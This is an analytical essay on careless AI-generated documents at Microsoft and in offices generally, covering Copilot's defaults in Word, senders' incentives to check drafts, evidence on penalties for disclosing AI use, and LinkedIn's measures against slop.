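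The letter says that employees are under pressure to use AI in almost every part of their jobs, often with little training and no reason given except speed. They then lose time learning new tools, fixing poor AI output and removing features that don't work well. Kanchwala's *'Working Here Is Joyless & Demoralising'* lists the group's demands, including a say in how the company builds and uses AI and an end to rewards or reprimands tied to AI use. The letter also covers the climate, data centres and military contracts, so people may have supported it for reasons unrelated to their daily work.

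The number of people who signed the letter does not appear to be public, so the Microsoft group, which accepts contractors and staff of subsidiaries, including LinkedIn, could speak for a few dozen people or for thousands. Microsoft does not appear to have answered the letter. By comparison, more than 1,000 Amazon employees, also unnamed, signed a letter about that company's AI plans in late 2025 (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company’s AI*).

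Some of the letter's claims have support elsewhere. Vibes' *Speed at all costs* (2026), a fact-check that Jukka Niiranen had Anthropic's model Claude write, cites a New York Times report that Microsoft reduced one employee's stock award. Part of the reason was that the employee hadn't consistently shown speed and a willingness to experiment, including with AI. This is one case, and AI was only part of the reason, but it suggests that the link between AI use and rewards is real. The fact-check found no independent evidence about the quality of the training.

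The reported complaints also differ somewhat from Roslansky's. The workers describe repairing bad AI output, but they may have requested some of it themselves, and much of it concerns software.

Microsoft's leaders are still pushing AI. On 2 December, *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template for a company* (Arshad, 2026) quoted Nadella as saying that not every team had "got the memo" on AI. A company can reasonably want its staff both to change how they work with AI and to waste fewer tokens, but an employee may find it hard to tell which the next review will reward.

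### Overwork, skill, habit and convenience

A sender has a selfish reason to check an AI draft only when checking costs less than the trouble it is likely to prevent. Let *k* be the minutes that checking takes, *q* the chance that skipping it gets the sender into trouble, and *L* the cost of that trouble, also in minutes. Checking pays for the sender when

*k* < *q* × *L*.

Suppose the planning manager would need 15 minutes to edit her proposal. If one unedited draft in 20 leads to two hours of awkward questions and rewriting, she loses an average of six minutes by skipping the edit, so she is better off sending the draft as it is. The 80 minutes that her eight readers lose don't affect her decision unless she cares about the readers or they complain.

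A reward for using AI also doesn't affect whether an employee checks the text, because she gets the reward either way. A mandate may therefore lead to more AI documents without making people less careful with each one. It could still lower the average quality by encouraging documents nobody needs, which senders have less reason to check because a mistake is unlikely to cause them trouble.

Overwork makes it harder to spare 15 minutes for checking, so it is a plausible reason for not doing it. But it doesn't explain well why the manager sent 1,200 words, since sending the three lines she had already typed would have been quicker. She must also think that her readers expect a proper document or that a longer one will impress them, which made more sense when a polished document took work.

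An employee who lacks skill may think a draft is fine when it isn't, and so underestimate *q*. One vice president in the January analysis complained of a "huge mandate" to use AI with no description of what good output looks like. People who felt competent with AI tools were less likely to send poor work, which fits this explanation. However, conscientious people may also be more likely to learn the tools properly.

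Other people were careless writers before they had AI, as Collins suspected. The Freelancer.com study by Cui and colleagues gives this some support, since workers who had tailored their own letters better also spent longer editing the AI's letters. Care seems to be partly a lasting habit, so a company that dropped its mandate would still have some careless senders.

The same study is also the best evidence that people send AI text without working on it simply because it is convenient. The workers were bidding for jobs for themselves, with no employer telling them to use AI or counting their tokens, yet they sent most of the generated letters almost immediately. Three more minutes of editing was associated with a better chance of an offer, but on a $100 job that increase was worth only about 29 cents. Even if the editing caused the whole increase, many people would reasonably have skipped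 it.

Convenience is therefore probably the main reason people send AI text they haven't worked on, with overwork making the problem worse and mandates adding to the volume. Much better evidence on mandates could come from a company that introduced one in some departments before others and asked recipients in both groups about the documents they were getting. Microsoft could have done this in 2025, when Liuson's memo went to one division, but nobody appears to have published a comparison.

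Whoever sent Roslansky the document had more reason than most to check it, since few people want an executive vice president to think they are careless. The sender may have believed it was good, or not expected him to notice that an AI had written it. The sender may also have assumed that Roslansky would approve because he is in charge of Word. Roslansky didn't say whether he had asked the sender about it.

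## How far Microsoft is responsible

If people send unedited AI text mainly because it is convenient, Microsoft bears some responsibility for the habit because it put an AI writer inside Word. Microsoft's critics have mostly asserted this without looking closely at the software. The company's own help pages support a stronger case against it, but they also weaken parts of that case.

### The critics' case

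Jez Corden made the angriest version of the case in his Windows Central article on Roslansky's post. He complained about data centres, the price of computer parts, AI companies' use of other people's writing and the poor state of Windows. He also called Microsoft "the undisputed monarch of AI slop" and accused it of "AI psychosis". Some of these complaints may be fair, but they have little to do with a bad document in an executive's inbox. For example, people could still use Microsoft's tools to write empty memos even if the company paid for all the writing its suppliers trained on.

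Corden argues that Microsoft pushed this technology on the world and that its executives, who now complain about the results, should accept some of the blame. He doesn't explain what Microsoft should have done differently. He also doesn't mention that Word can both draft and summarise documents, which would have made his argument much stronger.

There are few other named critics. 黑白 found it ironic that the complaint came from a company that had spent the past year putting Copilot into Windows, Office, Edge, Teams and Outlook, and was urging businesses to adopt AI agents. It also noted that Microsoft had begun to pull back in Windows, where it was developing a button to uninstall AI features after users objected to its plans. Tbreak said only that Roslansky's position "sits alongside" Microsoft's push to put AI in office software.

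A stronger argument than any of these is that the loop Roslansky complained about is what happens when two Microsoft features work as advertised. Microsoft offers the sender a tool that turns a few lines into a document, and offers the recipient a tool that turns the document back into a few lines. It puts both in programs that people already have open, advertises the time they save, and has pressed some of its own staff to use AI.

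### Both ends of the loop in Word

Suppose the planning manager opens a blank document in Word. A Copilot button floats in the corner. When she clicks it, a chat pane opens with editing mode already on, so Copilot can write straight into the document. Microsoft's *Welcome to Copilot in Word* suggests prompts she could adapt, including a prompt for a customer brief with "background, benefits, risks, and next steps" in which she has to fill in only the subject and the audience. Unless she adds source material or Copilot finds some, the model has to come up with the benefits and risks by itself.

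Microsoft also reassures her on that page that "Prompts do not need to be perfect." It gives good advice about adding details such as length, tone and source material, but it doesn't suggest telling Copilot what the readers don't already know, which is where her proposal went wrong.

When a department head opens the finished proposal, he may see a summary above the text. Microsoft's *Create a summary of your document with Copilot in Word* recommends this feature to people who have "just received a lengthy document to review". He can also ask Copilot for a summary himself, using ready-made prompts such as "Summarize this document in five bullets."

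The summary feature dates from 2024. Visser (2024), a product manager on the Word team, introduced it in *Automatically summarize Word documents with Copilot*, writing that "We live in a world of content abundance". She promised that readers could grasp the main ideas "without having to read through the entire document". Roslansky's phrase "very expensive way to avoid writing and reading" describes the same service in harsher terms.

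These features come with different defaults, and some are easier to avoid than others:

| Feature | Default | Ways to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Editing mode in Word | On when the user opens Copilot | Choose "Chat only" |
| Automatic summary | Open for people with a work licence, on documents of at least 200 words in Microsoft's online storage | Collapse it; an employer's settings can also affect it |
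| Floating Copilot button | Visible to everyone with access to Copilot | Move it to the edge of the page or the ribbon; users with personal accounts can turn Copilot off |

Users had less choice when the summaries were new. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot’s Automatic Summary for Word Documents* (2024) found no way to disable them except by removing a person's Copilot licence.

There is less documentation for the other programs. Copilot also drafts and summarises email in Outlook, though the floating button doesn't appear there. In January 2026 Microsoft began letting Copilot's chat in Outlook draw on a user's whole inbox, calendar and meetings. In Teams, where much of the text comes from conversation, Copilot probably does more summarising than drafting.

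### How Microsoft moved Copilot onto the page

Copilot used to be in the ribbon, the strip of commands along the top of an Office program. In November 2025, Microsoft told customers' administrators that it would move the chat button onto the document to make it easier to find and use. According to a copy of that notice, *Updated UI for Copilot Chat entry point* (2025), the feature would stay "ON by default", though administrators could disable it. The new button also suggests what to do next. *New Copilot entry points, smart suggestions, and keyboard-first design*, a Microsoft post, says the suggestions start by "helping you decide what to write".

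That phrase is more revealing than the button's position. A person who doesn't yet know what to write may need more time to think, or may have nothing to add. Suggestions can help in the first case, but in the second they may produce a document that nobody needed.

In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) made a more capable Copilot the default in Word, Excel and PowerPoint for paying Copilot customers. Earlier versions had mostly answered questions, while this one could carry out a series of edits itself. Sumit Chauhan, who leads the Office products, wrote that it takes users "from a blank page to a polished document faster" and that Copilot was most valuable when it did the work rather than just suggesting steps. TechSpot's *Microsoft rolls out Copilot "vibe working" mode for Word, Excel, and PowerPoint* adapted the term "vibe working" from "vibe coding", in which people describe a program and let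 an AI write it.

A polished document used to be decent evidence that somebody had thought about its subject, but Microsoft was now advertising a way to get the polish without that thought. Its training material lists cover letters, along with marketing plans and outlines, as things to draft in Word.

Microsoft's marketing to executives is grander. Its annual Work Trend Index reports on how AI is changing work. According to Vibes, the 2025 and 2026 editions describe "human-agent teams" in which every employee becomes an "agent boss" and leaders adjust a "human-agent ratio". (An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself.) A good boss checks subordinates' work before passing it on, so the phrase "agent boss" could encourage careful use. But a company can improve its ratio of agents to humans without anyone checking whether the agents' work is useful.

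### What users see before they send

Microsoft does build some review into Copilot. After Copilot drafts something, the user can keep it, discard it or ask for changes. In a shared document, Copilot shows its proposed changes in the chat and makes them only after the user approves. Microsoft says this stops people from sharing something with collaborators "by accident".

These steps help people catch mistakes when they read a draft, but they do little about a sender who doesn't read it, since she can keep the draft with one click and Word can't detect whether she has read it. The preview also doesn't cover the simplest case, in which she drafts a new document alone and attaches it to an email.

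Microsoft's introduction to Copilot in Word tells users to review the result but doesn't warn them that the text might be wrong. They may see such a warning elsewhere, including on the screen as they work. But a warning about errors would not have saved Roslansky his ten minutes, because he complained that the document was empty, not that it was inaccurate.

The introduction also suggests prompts that would help a careful sender. She can ask Copilot which parts of a document may be unclear to a customer, or have it "pressure-test ideas". If the planning manager had asked what her department heads would want to know before agreeing to October, the answer might well have included when the sales forecast would be ready. So the software can also help with the thinking, but the sender has to ask it to.

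### What Microsoft's leaders have said about slop

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's CEO, discussed slop in public before Roslansky did. He published the post that led people to call the company "Microslop" on 29 December 2025, according to GamesRadar+'s *Microsoft CEO resorts to blogging in defense of AI*. He wanted people to "get beyond the arguments of slop vs sophistication" and find a new equilibrium "in terms of our ‘theory of the mind’", as quoted in ITPro's *Satya Nadella needs to remember the Streisand effect for 'AI slop'*.

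Many readers took this as a request to stop using the word. An earlier Windows Central article put that reading in its headline and predicted that people would keep calling Microsoft's AI features slop. Techdirt's *Microsoft CEO Laments Criticism Of “AI Slop”* criticised Microsoft's record on AI but called the post itself "fairly innocuous". Techdirt's reading seems closer to the text, since Nadella asked for a different argument and didn't deny that slop exists. TechSpot later reported him as saying that no one wants "sloppy" AI.

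His clumsy phrase is also more relevant to office documents than the mockery suggested. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean working out what other people know and think. If recipients can no longer tell from a document whether its sender understands the subject, they need a new way to find out.

Corden wrote that Asha Sharma, the head of Xbox, had repeatedly used "AI slop" for poor products such as Microsoft's own "gaming Copilot". He didn't quote her or say when she had used it, so this is weak evidence about what she meant. If Corden was right, she went further than Roslansky, who blamed the way somebody had used a product and didn't say whose product it was. LinkedIn, which Roslansky also oversaw, gave its users a "seems like AI slop" button in July 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

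These remarks are consistent, since a company can think that critics dismiss AI too easily and still dislike bad examples of it. The remarks also show that by the summer of 2026 Microsoft's leaders knew about the problem and were willing to name it, which makes it harder to excuse the company for not studying it in Word.

### Replies on Microsoft's behalf

Microsoft doesn't appear to have answered Corden, so other people have to make its defence. Part of that defence is that Roslansky never rejected AI, and someone who sells word processors may complain about bad writing. This is a good reply to the charge of hypocrisy, but it doesn't settle whether Microsoft shares the blame, because even a consistent executive can run a product with bad side effects.

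The researchers who coined "workslop" put most of the blame on managers who overstretch their staff and issue vague AI mandates. This may shift much of the blame from Microsoft to its customers, but not all of it, because a vague mandate does more damage when the tool can produce two tidy pages in a minute. It also doesn't reduce any blame Microsoft bears as an employer.

Quickenden (2026) wrote in *Stop the AI Slop* on 29 August that slop "isn't a Copilot problem" but "a human process problem". That week he had opened presentations from colleagues that looked perfect but had no "so what". Quickenden holds Microsoft's MVP award for outside experts and uses Copilot with customers, so he has reasons to take the company's side. He is still right that his colleagues could have read their slides before sending them.

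But the sender's responsibility doesn't rule out Microsoft's. A driver who speeds is to blame for a crash, but a town that put a school on a fast, straight road may have made crashes more likely. Engineers look at the road because they can change it once, while drivers have to decide well every day, and Word's designers are in the same position as those engineers.

Copilot's benefits are a better defence. Regular users in Microsoft's trial spent 31% less time on email, and some people write much more clearly with help. If Microsoft removed drafting from Word to stop careless memos, those people would lose something, and careless writers could still paste text from another chatbot. This is a strong argument against removing the feature, but a weak one against changing a default or asking users a question before drafting.

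### Did Microsoft help to cause the problem?

The sender of Roslansky's document may not have used Copilot. In that case, Microsoft might have only supplied the program that opened the document.

Microsoft's contribution to AI-written office documents in general is whatever it added by putting Copilot where people write, rather than somewhere harder to reach. Most workers in Microsoft's Copilot trial could already use other AI tools, so many of these documents would exist without Copilot.

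Placement does seem to increase use. Microsoft's *Shaping Copilot across Word, Excel, and PowerPoint for the flow of work*, a post from June 2026, reports "increased engagement" after the button moved. Collab365's *Microsoft gives Copilot a faster, cleaner look inside everyday Office apps* reports rises of 27% to 43% across Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook after earlier changes inside the programs. Chauhan reported that weekly attempts to use the new Copilot in Word had risen by 52% per user, but the model had improved at the same time, so that figure doesn't measure the effect of placement alone.

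More use leads to more careless documents unless people also become more careful. Let *s* be the share of AI drafts that people send without proper checking, and let use grow by a fraction *g*. The number of careless drafts rises unless the share falls to

*s* / (1 + *g*)

or lower. Suppose a company's staff send 100 AI drafts a month, ten of them careless. If use grows by 43%, they will send 143, and the careless share would have to fall from 10% to 7% just to keep the number at ten. With growth of 27%, it would have to fall to just under 8%.

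The real effect could be much smaller. People use Copilot for summaries and formulas as well as drafts, and almost a quarter of the prompts in Microsoft's study of its chat were requests to edit text. Some of the growth may also have come from people who switched from ChatGPT, and their switch may not have added any AI documents. The new users might also be more careful than the old ones, though a button on the page seems more likely to attract people with less of a plan.

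Nobody appears to have published a study of whether default buttons increase careless use. Microsoft could test this because it introduced the button in stages, starting in December 2025 with some business users who had no Copilot licence. It could compare how much those users and similar people without the button edited AI drafts, and how soon they shared them. If the users with the button shared more drafts within a minute or two, that would be fairly good evidence that the default increases careless use.

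Microsoft's published figures don't settle the question, because the ratings come only from people who asked for the text. According to Chauhan's post, the share of users who gave Copilot a thumbs-up in Word rose by 21%. The planning manager might well give her proposal a thumbs-up, since it took five minutes and looks professional, but the eight people who lost 80 minutes to it can't rate it.

Microsoft has therefore probably increased the number of AI-written office documents, including careless ones. The size of the increase is unknown, and it could be close to zero in firms that already used other chatbots heavily.

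### Could it have prevented the harm at reasonable cost?

Microsoft can't make people think, and it can't know that the new calendar depends on a sales forecast nobody has mentioned. But it could have tried some simple changes.

Microsoft could open the automatic summary for an author just before she shares a document. When Microsoft launched the summary, it opened collapsed for the document's author, and Visser suggested expanding it to see "how the document will come across to your audience". If it opened before sharing, the planning manager would see her 1,200 words reduced to five points, three of which would suit almost any proposal. She might cut the document down, or remember the forecast. The software already produces these summaries, so the main drawback would be the interruption.

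Copilot could also ask one question before drafting, such as what the readers need to know that isn't in the files.

The question would take up everyone's time, including that of people who were going to check anyway. If it took ten seconds, it would add about 17 minutes over 100 drafts. If BetterUp's guess of 20 extra minutes per piece of workslop is roughly right, preventing one bad document in every 100 drafts would save more time than the question takes. But people soon learn to click through questions they see every day, and careless senders would learn to do so soonest.

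Microsoft can change this part of the software when it wants to. Office Watch's *Microsoft buries the Copilot button and floats a nag in its place* reports that customers disliked the floating button, and that a request to disable it was among the most popular in Microsoft's feedback system. In June 2026 Microsoft announced that users could move the button back to the ribbon, and that it would stay docked while they worked on a document. Microsoft's *The Copilot Dynamic Action Button in Word Excel and PowerPoint* gives the same month for the end of the worldwide rollout, so the company responded before the rollout had finished.

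Those complaints came from writers who found the button annoying. Someone who receives a document with no substance complains to or about the colleague who sent it, if they complain at all, so the Word team never hears about it. Microsoft therefore responded by giving writers more control, which didn't help readers.

It is fair to criticize Microsoft for not testing easy preventive steps, but nobody has shown that these steps work in Word, so it would be unfair to say the company could have prevented the harm.

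### Does Microsoft profit from it?

Microsoft earns money from both ends of the loop, drafting and summarising, because Copilot in Word needs an eligible subscription or licence. But it doesn't necessarily earn more from each extra document. A customer on a fixed subscription pays the same for two drafts a month as for 200, while Microsoft has to pay for the computing. A pointless document that somebody then summarises therefore loses Microsoft a little money, as well as wasting the reader's time.

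The more padded documents a company's staff receive, the more useful a Copilot work licence looks, because summaries open automatically only for people who have one. An employer that bought Copilot for staff who write reports may end up buying it for their readers too. Microsoft therefore has an incentive to encourage padding, but there is no evidence that it planned to create work for its summariser, and long documents were already tiresome before AI.

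Microsoft also has a commercial reason to care about quality, because employers may cancel if drafts keep disappointing recipients. But cancellations come slowly, while a rise in weekly use shows up at once. The measures in Chauhan's post were use, retention of new users, and satisfaction. A team that watches only those will tend to build whatever produces more drafts.

Vibes mentions a worse example from Scout, a Microsoft AI assistant. A leaked planning document listed "Make people addicted" as phase one. Nadella called that a non-goal, and a plan for Scout isn't evidence of how Microsoft designed Word. But the document does suggest that some people at the company saw heavy use as an end in itself.

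Microsoft earns money from these features and holds the data on how people use them, so it is more reasonable to expect Microsoft than the planning manager's employer to pay for a study of the side effects. Profiting from the features doesn't by itself mean Microsoft has done anything wrong.

### Microsoft as vendor and as employer

Microsoft shares responsibility with its customers because their decisions also affect how employees use its products. A customer's executives choose to buy licences, its administrators can change some of the settings, and its managers decide whether to reward AI use. If the planning manager's company issued a vague mandate and left every default on, it deserves more of the blame for her proposal than Microsoft does. Microsoft bears more responsibility when the customer is a small firm with no administrator to think about settings, because the defaults then matter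 more.

As an employer, Microsoft has no customer to share the blame with. It supplied the tools, told at least one division that using AI was "no longer optional", and then had to discourage staff from wasting tokens. In the open letter that Kerr reported, some workers blamed the pressure to use AI for worse work and products. If a Microsoft employee sent Roslansky the document to look productive, the company is about as directly responsible as an employer can be.

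But nobody has the facts to support this stronger charge. Roslansky didn't identify the sender, and the published accounts of pressure to use AI at Microsoft are mostly about programming. Vibes suggests that customers ask Microsoft how its vision of AI at work is going in its own offices. Microsoft could answer by surveying its staff every few months on how many useless AI documents their colleagues had sent them, and publishing the results next to the figures for time saved.

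Roslansky had been in charge of Word since 2025, and Microsoft put Copilot on the page and made the new drafting mode the default while he ran the program. Another executive had taken over Copilot by the time the new mode became the default, and it isn't public who chose the settings. Most people who receive a document like the one he received can only complain to the sender, but Roslansky could also have asked the Word team what its software does before a document is sent.

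## What reduces careless AI documents at work

In the weeks before Roslansky posted his complaint, researchers were asking Microsoft employees how colleagues should share work they had done with AI. Most said, in effect, that senders should read it first. It is less clear what would get people to do that. If senders are asked to disclose that they used AI, those who answer honestly can lose some of their colleagues' trust, and LinkedIn's campaign against slop relies on powers that few people have over a private document.

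### What Microsoft's employees expect of each other

Researchers from Microsoft, Oregon State University and the University of California, Davis, published *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* in September 2026. They interviewed 22 employees for about an hour each, then sent a survey to 20,000 and received 1,534 valid responses. In one optional question, they asked what counts as good and bad practice "when a coworker uses AI on work that reaches you". The survey closed at least a week before Roslansky's post, so his complaint can't have prompted the answers.

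Three language models sorted the 991 usable answers into themes that two of the researchers had approved. These were the main ones that bear on documents:

| What respondents expected of a sender | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Read and check the work before sending it | 630 | 63.6% |
| Understand it well enough to explain and defend it | 216 | 21.8% |
| Don't leave the checking, cutting or interpreting to the reader | 187 | 18.9% |
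| Challenge the AI's output before accepting it | 165 | 16.6% |
| Say that AI was involved, and how much | 118 | 11.9% |
| Fit the work to its project and readers | 96 | 9.7% |
| Say what you checked and what is still open | 48 | 4.8% |

The 187 people who described AI as moving work to the reader are 18.9% of those who answered this question, or about 12% of everyone surveyed. Nobody asked the others whether it had happened to them. All the shares count points that people raised unprompted, so the 88% who didn't mention disclosure may still care about it. Still, more than five times as many people mentioned reading the work as mentioned disclosing AI use.

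Some respondents' complaints resemble Roslansky's. One said a colleague had an AI summarise a document the respondent had written, then asked the respondent whether the summary was correct. Another feared that one AI would write a message and a second would answer it, completing the loop that stopped with Roslansky.

The study covers one company that makes AI tools. Only 10.7% of invited employees responded, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. About 70% of the valid respondents used AI several times a day, and nearly a third were software engineers. The researchers think the findings apply better to other large technology companies than to small or regulated ones.

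A bigger limitation is that the survey recorded what people want from their colleagues, and some of them presumably send unread drafts themselves. One respondent wrote that everyone dumps their work into AI, adding "I do too, because they tell me to". The planning manager would probably agree that people should read a proposal before sending it, but she didn't read hers closely.

### Making it worth the sender's time

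The planning manager had no selfish reason to edit her proposal, because editing would have taken her 15 minutes and skipping it lost her only six on average. A rule requiring people to read documents before sending them would not change either time unless somebody enforced it.

Her readers could give her more reason to edit by sending back more unedited drafts. If one in eight came back with two hours of questions, instead of one in 20, she would spend an average of 15 minutes per draft answering them, and skipping the edit would no longer save her time. Better software could shorten the checking, for instance by listing every claim in the draft that came from neither her prompt nor the company's files. If checking took five minutes, it would save her time even if only one unedited draft in 20 came back.

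Making the AI more reliable can backfire. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a theoretical paper, models workers who choose how much to delegate to an AI and how much of its output to check. In the model, a better AI or stronger incentives don't always improve quality, because workers may change those choices in response.

The manager's numbers show how this could happen. If one AI draft in four were bad, skipping the check would lose her 30 minutes on average, so she would check every draft. If she caught every problem, her readers would get no bad proposals. If a better model then reduced the bad drafts to one in ten, skipping would lose her only 12 minutes, so she would stop checking and a tenth of the proposals her readers received would be bad. With a model that failed once in 100 drafts, she still wouldn't check, but her readers would rarely get a bad one. Her readers are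 therefore worst off when the model is good enough that she stops checking but still often produces bad drafts.

Recipients may also affect how careful senders are. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) gave people a real task online and told some of them that an AI would evaluate the result. These people produced more than those with a human evaluator, but the quality was lower when comparing the same amount of work. They were also more likely to use outside tools such as language models, although this didn't appear to explain the lower quality. The evidence is only suggestive, because grading work differs from summarising a memo. But if the effect also applies to summaries, an executive who tells people that his AI summarises their documents may start to receive worse ones.

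### What it costs to admit using AI

Some workers object to disclosing AI use, so a disclosure rule may be harder to adopt than it looks. One Microsoft respondent compared disclosure to telling a colleague that you had googled the answer. Fifty others, or 5% of those who answered the question, said that AI use is now too ordinary to need special disclosure or that it is unprofessional *not* to use AI.

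Senders have a good reason to keep quiet. In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann describe 13 experiments on what happens when people reveal that they used AI. The experiments involved more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts and hiring managers, and trust fell in every one. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives some of the sizes:

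- Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading.
- Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use.
- Clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less.

Trust fell even when people said that the AI had only proofread their work, or that a human had reviewed its output. EGADE Business School's *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, a summary by the two researchers, explains the drop as a loss of legitimacy, because readers expect human effort in writing and a person who admits to using AI seems to have broken that norm. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so an employer can't prevent the drop by making everyone disclose.

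*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) examines how people judge a colleague's character and ability. Dolan (2025) describes its four experiments in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In the first, 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary software dashboard at work, and the AI group expected others to think them lazier and less competent. The second suggests they were right. Its 1,215 participants read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from another source or no help, and rated the AI users lazier, less competent and less diligent.

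In the third experiment, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers, knowing that their own pay would depend on how well their candidate performed. Those who didn't use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't use it either, while frequent users were more likely to prefer candidates who used it daily. The last experiment, with 1,006 people, is the most encouraging for office workers because the penalty for using AI disappeared when the job was a digital one that clearly suited AI, such as sending personalised emails.

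The two research groups got different results on whether familiarity with AI helps. Reif and colleagues found that frequent AI users were less likely to see other users as lazy, but Schilke and Reimann found that frequent use didn't prevent the loss of trust. Both results may be right, because a person can believe that an AI user works hard and still be less willing to rely on the work.

The penalty may also be larger for some employees than others. *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,026 engineers reviewed the same piece of code. Reviewers who believed its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower, and the difference was larger for women and older workers. A company that makes everyone disclose AI use could therefore harm these groups more.

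Not every experiment finds a penalty for disclosing AI use. Prajod and Cools (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, compared news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one, and concluded that only some disclosures reduce trust, though the study had only 40 participants. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites a larger experiment in which labelling texts as AI-generated had no significant effect on how credible they seemed. But these studies concern published texts, and judging those is different from judging a colleague.

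There is good evidence that people who admit to using AI face a penalty, but its size in a real office is uncertain. Participants in Reif and colleagues' experiments judged strangers from a few lines of text. Reif told Dolan that the effect could be weaker for employees whose colleagues already know they work hard.

These experiments also do not show that the loss of trust is a mistake. If people check AI drafts less carefully than their own writing, recipients are right to be more suspicious of a document when they hear that AI wrote it. Disclosure then works as it should, though senders who did check everything also lose trust.

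Schilke and Reimann found that people are trusted less when someone else exposes their AI use than when they admit it. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as admission does, a sender who cares only about trust should admit using AI whenever the chance of exposure is above one half. Whoever wrote to Roslansky would have done better to admit it, since Roslansky could tell anyway.

### When a disclosure rule makes things worse

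Rules that make AI use visible can discourage useful AI use along with slop. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on an AI's recommendations when an evaluator could see how much they used them, and they performed worse as a result. Their caution was reasonable, because evaluators penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

Enforcing disclosure is also difficult. Schilke and Reimann recommend tools such as AI detectors for companies that require disclosure, but a detector would flag a carefully checked AI draft along with a careless one.

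People who look for signs of AI by eye have the same trouble. In the Microsoft survey, 76 respondents treated stock phrases or formatting as evidence that nobody had reviewed the work, and one complained about long dashes. If an office starts judging documents by their dashes, many senders will remove them. Van Nuenen and colleagues point out that making AI text pass as human takes substantial effort, which a sender could have spent on the content.

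The worst form of disclosure is probably the label "AI-generated, please verify". Only 14 Microsoft respondents mentioned it, but they were angry about it, and one felt that colleagues were "subcontracting the work to ME". If the planning manager had put this label on her proposal, she would have saved herself a 15-minute check. The eight department heads would have spent two hours in total if each had done the check instead, and they still couldn't have verified the timing of the sales forecast because it isn't in the document. She would also have lost some of their trust, as people usually do when they admit to using AI.

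She could instead have written that she had confirmed the year-end dates with the accounts team but hadn't asked anyone whether October suits sales. Her readers would then have known what still needed checking, and writing it might have reminded her about the forecast. Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that she would still lose some trust by mentioning the AI, even though the note would help her readers.

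### Competence, control and trust

In Niederhoffer and colleagues' workslop survey, people who felt competent with AI tools and in control of them were half as likely to create workslop. The researchers also write that trust within the team "reduced workslop by 61%". Both results are based on people's own accounts of the work they sent.

A survey like this can show only that trust and better work go together, so the word "reduced" is too strong. Bad documents could instead lower a team's trust, since workslop makes many recipients trust the sender less. Understaffing could also damage both trust and quality.

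Another problem with the result for competence is that respondents judged their own work, and someone who wrongly feels competent with AI may not notice that a document is poor. Some of the confident employees who reported sending little workslop may therefore have sent a lot of it.

Many employees would also still send workslop if they were half as likely to do so. In the survey, 53% of people admitted sending some. If half of employees felt competent and in control, and were half as likely as the rest to send it, about 35% of them would send it, compared with 71% of the rest. Even if training made every employee feel competent and in control, and the whole difference were causal, about 35% would still send some.

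Niederhoffer and colleagues recommend AI training, clear expectations, proper review of AI work, and having employees show each other how they use the tools. They also imagine a new job, the "AI collaboration architect". Most of this is sensible and cheap enough to try without proof that it works, though the new job may not be. A company could test the training by giving it first to a randomly chosen half of its teams, then asking the people who receive those teams' documents whether the documents had improved.

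Trust could help with disclosure in particular. Someone who expects colleagues to be reasonable about AI can say "I haven't checked the third section" without much fear. Schilke and Reimann suggest making AI use a normal part of the workplace, but in their own results a favourable attitude to technology only reduced the penalty for disclosure and didn't remove it.

### LinkedIn's campaign against slop

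Roslansky's other business, LinkedIn, has gone further than giving advice and has limited the reach of slop. The site used to help users write posts with AI, and its composing box still had a big "rewrite with AI" button when it introduced an early system for limiting slop, according to Engadget's *LinkedIn doesn't want your AI slop anymore*. The system used a classifier, software that sorts posts into categories. LinkedIn's engineers and editors had looked for patterns that separate posts with some perspective or expertise from those that only repeat existing ideas. LinkedIn stopped recommending posts that the classifier caught to other users, but the author's connections and followers could still see them.

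In July 2026 Pangram, a company that makes AI-detection software, published an estimate of how much of the site AI had written. Pangram had launched a browser extension in April that checks social media posts as people scroll past them. ThePrint reports that users who opted in shared their results anonymously, which gave the company data on more than a million posts. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* gives the shares that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated between April and June:

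| Platform | Posts of 50 to 250 words | Posts of more than 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

A third of the items scanned and 62% of those flagged came from LinkedIn, according to PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows*. A LinkedIn item was therefore about three times as likely to be flagged as an item from the other four sites.

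People who install an AI detector aren't typical users, and they see the posts each site's software selects for them. Pangram also benefits when AI text looks common. The 41% is therefore a rough estimate for the posts these people saw. It also measures AI authorship, and an AI-written post isn't necessarily slop.

404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* quotes Pangram as being surprised that people were so willing to let AI speak for them under their real names. This is discouraging for offices, because LinkedIn's users post in front of colleagues and possible employers, and many of them evidently don't think AI text will hurt them.

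On 30 July LinkedIn added a "Seems like AI slop" option to the menu on each post. It also announced that it would replace "enhance your post", its AI tool for improving drafts, with a proofreader that preserves the user's voice (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button*). Hari Srinivasan, LinkedIn's chief product officer, said the reports would help tune the site's classifiers because "slop is hard to define and the definition changes". Srinivasan noted that many people use AI to refine their thoughts, and didn't object to AI as such.

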